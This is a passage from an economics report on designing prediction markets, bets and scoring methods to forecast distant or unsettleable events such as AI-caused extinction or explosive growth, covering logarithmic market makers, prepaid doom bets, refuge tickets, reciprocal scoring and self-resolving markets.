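Long Bets, a site for public wagers whose proceeds go to charity, does something similar. It puts the stakes in an investment fund, but half of the growth goes to the foundation that runs the site, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. For his ten-year bet on the stock market, the investor Warren Buffett instead had $640,000 of stakes invested in a US Treasury bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and later in shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

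Staking shares instead of dollars would remove much of the cost of waiting, but it would also change what the price means. In the example at the start of this report, an event with a 30 per cent chance traded at 18 cents because a dollar would be worth half as much to traders if it happened. If traders staked shares that would double in value in that case, the gain would offset the lower value of a dollar, and "yes" would cost 30 per cent of the stake. This could make the price easier to interpret for traders whose wealth follows the stock market.

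Investing the stake in shares could push the price of "yes" too high if traders fear losing their jobs to AI. If AI tripled share prices and made each dollar twice as valuable to these traders, "yes" would cost 72 per cent of the stake even though they gave the event only a 30 per cent chance. Investing in bonds instead would avoid the effect of rising share prices, as long as AI did not greatly change the value of the bonds, but bonds would normally earn less.

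### Subsidising a market maker

Even traders who want to bet may find nobody to bet against. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes payments to people who post standing offers to trade, especially offers close to the current price. A market's operator can also offer to trade with anyone, at a price set by a formula.

The best-known formula comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). It builds on scoring rules, which pay a forecaster more the higher the probability she gave to what happened. Each trader can change the current forecast and earns a reward for any improvement. The formula works as an automatic market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there is only one. A question about 2046 could therefore get a forecast even if only one expert were interested in it.

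In the logarithmic version, suppose traders have bought x "yes" contracts and y "no" contracts so far. The cost function is:

C(x, y) = b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases C. The price of the next small purchase of "yes" is:

price = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

The operator chooses b. With a larger b, it takes more contracts to move the price, and the operator may lose more money.

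Before anyone trades, x and y are zero, the price is 50 cents and C is b·ln 2. If the event happens, the operator owes x dollars and has collected C(x, y) − b·ln 2. C is always greater than x, so the operator loses less than b·ln 2. The same reasoning applies if the event doesn't happen and the operator owes y dollars. If b is $1,000, the operator can lose at most $693, however many people trade.

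The logarithmic rule also suits questions that depend on one another. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that it is the only such rule in which a bet on one event, given a second, leaves the probability of the second unchanged. For example, people could bet on how fast the economy would grow if AGI arrived by 2040 without moving the market's estimate of whether AGI will arrive by then.

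This market maker guarantees traders someone to trade with, but it does not pay them to wait. For the ten-year event with a 5 per cent chance, with b at $1,000, a trader would have to buy 2,944 "no" contracts for $2,303 to move the price from 50 cents to 5. Her average profit would be $495, but the same money in bonds would earn $1,448.

She would do better to stop buying "no" contracts once the next one cost 58.3 cents, which leaves "yes" at about 42 cents. A bigger subsidy would let her earn more, but she would stop at the same price. If the operator also paid interest at Kalshi's rate, she would keep buying until "yes" fell to about 20 cents, and if it matched the 5 per cent on bonds, she would continue until "yes" fell to 5 cents.

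## Contracts for outcomes that are hard to settle or leave no one to pay

Interest on stakes and subsidised market makers help only if a contract eventually pays out something worth having. A contract on transformative AI might not, for three reasons. Everyone might die, leaving nobody to collect. AI might make people so rich that the winner hardly notices the money. Or people might never agree on whether the event happened.

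A contract on extinction would trade at zero even if extinction were likely, because no one could be paid if it happened. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the similar example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the adviser is paid at the end of the quarter, and only a surviving firm can pay her, her best answer is zero, however bad the accounts look.

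### Paying the pessimist first

The simplest remedy is to pay the person who expects the disaster before it happens. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless AI that does not share human values has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so an AI that seized power and left survivors would not count as the end of the world. The world also counts as intact if everything looks normal, even if someone argues that an AI is deceiving us all.

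Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.5 per cent a year. Caplan could have doubled his money by lending it elsewhere at that rate, so he saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below it.

In a comment on the post, Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. It hardly differs. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank until 2030 at 3 per cent above inflation, he would owe $147 in inflation-adjusted dollars if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. That would be better than Caplan's offer whatever he thought the odds were. Caplan's offer is better only for someone who can't borrow at less than 5.5 per cent above inflation.

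Whether to borrow at all does depend on the odds. Suppose Yudkowsky has no cheaper credit and values spending 2 per cent less for each year he has to wait, provided he is alive to enjoy it. He then gains from the bet if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 per cent. That is equivalent to a hazard of about 3.4 per cent a year, roughly the gap between the bet's implied interest rate of 5.5 per cent and his discount rate of 2 per cent. The same hazard, λ, raises bond yields in the Ramsey rule, so the bet works like a very small private bond.

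Yudkowsky also has to spend the $100 to benefit from it. Money left in the bank does him no good if the world ends, and if the world survives, he will probably owe more than it has earned. Caplan can't demand full collateral, because Yudkowsky would then have to lock up more money than he received, so Caplan has to trust him to pay. If Caplan could earn 3 per cent elsewhere, a 27 per cent chance of default would wipe out his advantage.

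This bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He wrote below the post that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit the pattern by having Caplan bet on survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. With less than four years to go, the implied real interest rate is at least 19 per cent a year. On the same assumptions as before, the loan is worth taking only for someone who sees at least a 46 per cent chance of doom in that time. But $250 is a small enough sum that someone might also bet it to make a point.

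### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson wanted an asset that people could trade now and that would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets* he proposed tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Each ticket would give its owner a place for a set period. Traders could buy one years ahead and sell it at a profit if the danger grew, without ever going inside.

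The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. Hanson's later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, deals with this by pairing each refuge with an equally plain resort that offers little protection. The number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket would then indicate the level of danger. He cites a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person a year.

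If the two stays are equally comfortable, the difference in price should be roughly:

refuge price − resort price = d × s × L

Here d is the chance of a disaster during the stay, s is how much the refuge raises the holder's chance of surviving it, and L is what survival is worth to her. Suppose a week costs $500 at the resort and $1,500 in the refuge, and the refuge raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. If she values survival at $5 million, the extra $1,000 implies a 0.04 per cent chance of disaster that week, or about 2 per cent a year. If she values survival at only $500,000 because life after the disaster would be so bleak, the same prices imply 0.4 per cent a week, or about 19 per cent a year.

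Changes in the ratio would be easier to interpret than its level, as long as s and L stayed the same. Hanson also suggests tickets valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, so traders could compare the danger with and without it.

A commenter objected that the authorities would seize the refuges in a crisis. Hanson answers the general worry about access by saying that traders need only a decent chance of getting in, and that comparisons between policies go wrong only if a policy changes that chance. He concedes that ticket sales would not cover the costs.

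For AI, the bigger difficulty is the value of s. A sealed mine might protect people from a pandemic that someone had designed with AI's help, but probably not from a superintelligence trying to kill everyone. Against that threat s is close to zero, so the two tickets would cost about the same even if everyone expected it to succeed. A trader also wouldn't profit from a disaster that came without warning.

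### Bets on a world where everyone is rich

Prepayment also suits people who expect AI to make money almost worthless to them, since they too would rather have it now. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Caplan and Karnofsky on economic growth over twenty years. Unlike in a prepaid bet, the loser pays at the end, and the amount is adjusted for consumer prices.

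The adjustment protects the winner from inflation, but if Karnofsky wins because output has exploded, he will probably be much richer and will value the money less. The two could avoid this by staking a share of their wealth, because under logarithmic utility an extra 1 per cent of wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. They would then have to disclose their wealth and agree on how to value it. Output-linked securities would instead adjust the payment to the size of the whole economy.

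Official statistics might also miss the boom. Caplan promised to try to count "weird" production, such as goods that AI systems make in outer space and never sell. That kind of promise can settle a bet between two people who trust each other, but thousands of anonymous traders would want a firmer rule.

One option is to improve the judging. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and a language model assesses the evidence to settle the question. This might help with a dispute about whether an intelligence explosion had happened, though it would be awkward to use a model built by one of the companies involved. It would help less with a question about 2046, because most of the evidence does not exist yet.

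### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each person studies the question, discusses it with her own team and submits a forecast. The organiser then pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the *other* team's median. Everyone gets paid within weeks, so the method can handle questions about extinction as well as questions that nobody will ever settle.

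Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. If she expects the other team to be as careful and honest as she is, 10 per cent is also her best guess of that team's median forecast, so she earns most by reporting it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest when everyone expects the others to be honest.

There are other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, anyone who changed her answer would lose the prize. The first two equilibria disappear if all three people know that at least one of them always does the serious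 work, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, since people who have studied the risk for years disagree enormously about it.

A forecaster also has a reason to leave out something only she knows, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues suggest countering this with large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the whole team has only a 0.5 per cent chance of missing it.

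But the method does not correct an error that both teams share. If every forecaster privately puts the risk at 10 per cent but expects the others to say 2 per cent because it sounds more respectable, they will all report 2 per cent and collect the full prize. The organiser will see two independent teams in perfect agreement.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people they recruited online in June 2021. Participants answered ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes by trying to match the actual outcomes, and another by trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The scores below measure error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

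| Group | People | Median score, best guesses | Median score, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome when only best guesses were compared, and slightly worse when the comparison included each person's estimates of unlikely high and low values. Lehmann points out that this was not a test of two groups predicting each other. The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, and participants may have assumed that such experts would be close to the truth. The experiment also covered less than four weeks.

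In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the toll. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Agreement between the teams was therefore poor evidence of accuracy, at least about the death toll. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

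Lehmann reviews two related experiments. In one, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as scoring them against outcomes. In the other, the target was the group's median for questions about the takings of Australian films, and the truth for questions about other things. People were much less accurate on the film questions, though the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

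Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction. This method should make forecasters work harder than an ordinary survey would, but an organiser still could not check whether the extra work had made their forecasts more accurate.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the two teams work in parallel. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast one after another instead:

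1. Each trader sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee. All the others gain or lose according to whether they moved the forecast towards the last one or away from it.

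If the forecast was q0 before a trader arrived, she changed it to q and the last forecast is r, she receives:

b × [r × ln(q/q0) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q0))]

As in Hanson's market maker, b sets the scale of gains and losses. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the forecast from 40 to 60 per cent. She gains $24 if the last forecast is 80 per cent, breaks even if it is 50, and loses $16 if it is 30.

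Honesty can be an equilibrium because the last trader knows everything an earlier trader reported, and more. If later traders are honest, the earlier trader can't predict which way their information will move the forecast from her own estimate, so on average she expects the last forecast to equal it. Reporting that estimate therefore earns her the most.

A trader might still be tempted to exaggerate, because she earns more for agreeing with a confident final forecast than with a hesitant one. Paying the last few traders a flat fee prevents this, because the market then never scores her against someone who arrived soon after her. By the time the last forecast comes in, enough people have added independent information to dilute her influence. If the organiser pays a flat fee to the last 20 traders and wants to score about 80 others, the market should have a 1 per cent chance of closing after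 each report. Any one trader then has an 18 per cent chance of getting the flat fee.

This design discourages laziness better than reciprocal scoring does. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns anything.

The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have independent pieces of evidence. In a real market about AI, many traders will have read the same reports. Suppose the forecast starts at 10 per cent, and a chart of AI progress justifies doubling the odds, which raises it to 18 per cent. If five traders in a row each double the odds, believing that nobody before them has seen the chart, the forecast reaches 78 per cent. If it ends there, everyone who pushed it up makes money, and a trader who correctly moved it back towards 18 loses money. A wealthy manipulator could exploit the same weakness,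 because the traders who bet against her will not be paid for being right about the outcome.

The experimental evidence comes from a simpler version that pays out at the last price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, had six people trade in pairs of markets that differed only in whether an outside event settled them. The researchers expected traders to take each question at face value, because its wording was the only thing the traders all had in common. Trading was very similar in both kinds of market, though six people are far too few for a statistical test. Another experiment, *Self-resolving information markets: a comparative study*, found that the average accuracy of the two kinds of market was "practically equivalent".

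Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design when they published it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general type and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet, because the evidence is limited and most participants cannot understand how their answers affect their pay.

### Chains of contracts that settle soon

Another approach is to break a distant question into parts, some of which can be answered soon. Suppose an agreed measure tracks the share of research at leading AI laboratories that AI systems carry out themselves. One contract pays if this share passes 50 per cent by the end of 2027 (event A). The distant event is that the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2045 (event G).

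Two conditional contracts link them. Both pay a dollar if G happens, but the operator cancels all trades in the first and refunds the stakes if A does not happen, and does the same with the second if A does happen. Ignoring interest and differences in the value of a dollar, suppose the prices are:

| Contract | Price |
|---|---|
| A happens | 40 cents |
| G happens, with refunds unless A happens | 25 cents |
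| G happens, with refunds if A happens | 5 cents |

The law of total probability combines them by weighting each conditional probability by the chance that its condition holds:

P(G) = P(A) × P(G if A) + P(not A) × P(G if not A)

P(G) = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13

An ordinary contract on G should therefore cost 13 cents. Once the result for A is known, the price of that contract should rise to 25 cents or fall to 5, so a trader who understands the link between AI research and growth can profit by early 2028 instead of waiting until 2045.

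The conditional contract that remains in force after 2027 could still take up to seventeen years to settle. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and should know more. In this example, a contract could pay whatever the contract on G costs in January 2028. It would be worth 13 cents now, because it has a 40 per cent chance of paying 25 cents and a 60 per cent chance of paying 5. A new contract could then pay the 2030 price, and so on, so nobody would have to wait more than a few years.

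Only the last link in this chain depends on what happens to the economy. If traders in 2028 overestimate the chance of G by ten points, the people who make money that year are those who predicted the overestimate. The long-horizon problem could cause such an error, because it tends to push a price like 13 cents up towards 50.

The contract that settles in 2027 also checks the estimate that affects the answer less. A ten-point error in the 40 per cent for A changes the answer by two points, while the same error in the 25 per cent for G changes it by four. So even a perfect record of forecasting AI research would leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

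### Why a conditional price is not a causal effect

The prices of 25 and 5 cents do not show that handing research over to AI would raise the chance of explosive growth by 20 percentage points. Suppose laboratories hand it over only if present methods keep improving, and those improvements would make a boom just as likely if people went on doing the research. The prices would still be 25 and 5 cents, but forcing a laboratory to automate its research would not make a boom more likely.

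A conditional price can make a good policy look harmful. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates in a pandemic. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they are sure that masks save lives.

The same could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or fairly safe. Without a pause, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if AI is alarming and 2 per cent if it is safe, and a pause halves the risk in either case. Governments pause 80 per cent of the time if AI is alarming, but only 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. The chance of disaster is then 9 per cent if they pause and about 5 per cent if they don't. If market prices matched those chances, a minister who took them to show the effect of a pause would reject a policy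 that halves the risk. Hanson's conditional refuge tickets would have the same problem.

Karger and colleagues avoid the link between a policy and its circumstances by asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes. Nobody can observe that hypothetical world, so they need reciprocal scoring. A government could also break the link by choosing at random, but few governments would decide whether to pause AI that way.

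### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | What the price would mean | Main weakness | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid bet on extinction | Nobody survives to collect | A real interest rate that includes the believer's estimate of the yearly risk | Cheaper loans make it pointless, and the lender has to trust the borrower | Yes, for small private stakes |
| Refuge and resort tickets | Nobody survives to collect | The chance of disaster, multiplied by how much the refuge helps and what survival is worth | Shows little about disasters that no refuge can withstand | No |
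| Growth bet for a share of wealth | Money loses its value | Roughly the odds the two sides accept, if utility is logarithmic | Wealth is hard to check and collect | Caplan and Karnofsky's bet uses an inflation-adjusted sum instead |
| Reciprocal scoring | Nobody can settle the question, or nobody survives to collect | What skilled forecasters expect one another to say | Both teams can share an error | Yes, on short-term questions and Covid-19 policies |
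| Self-resolving market | Nobody can settle the question, or the answer comes too late | What traders expect the last forecast to be | Traders who rely on the same evidence can reinforce a mistake | Only simpler versions, in small experiments |
| Chain of conditional contracts | The answer comes too late | The chance of the distant event, given what happens first | Early results do not test the later links, and the prices do not measure cause and effect | Conditional contracts exist, but apparently no full chain of this kind |
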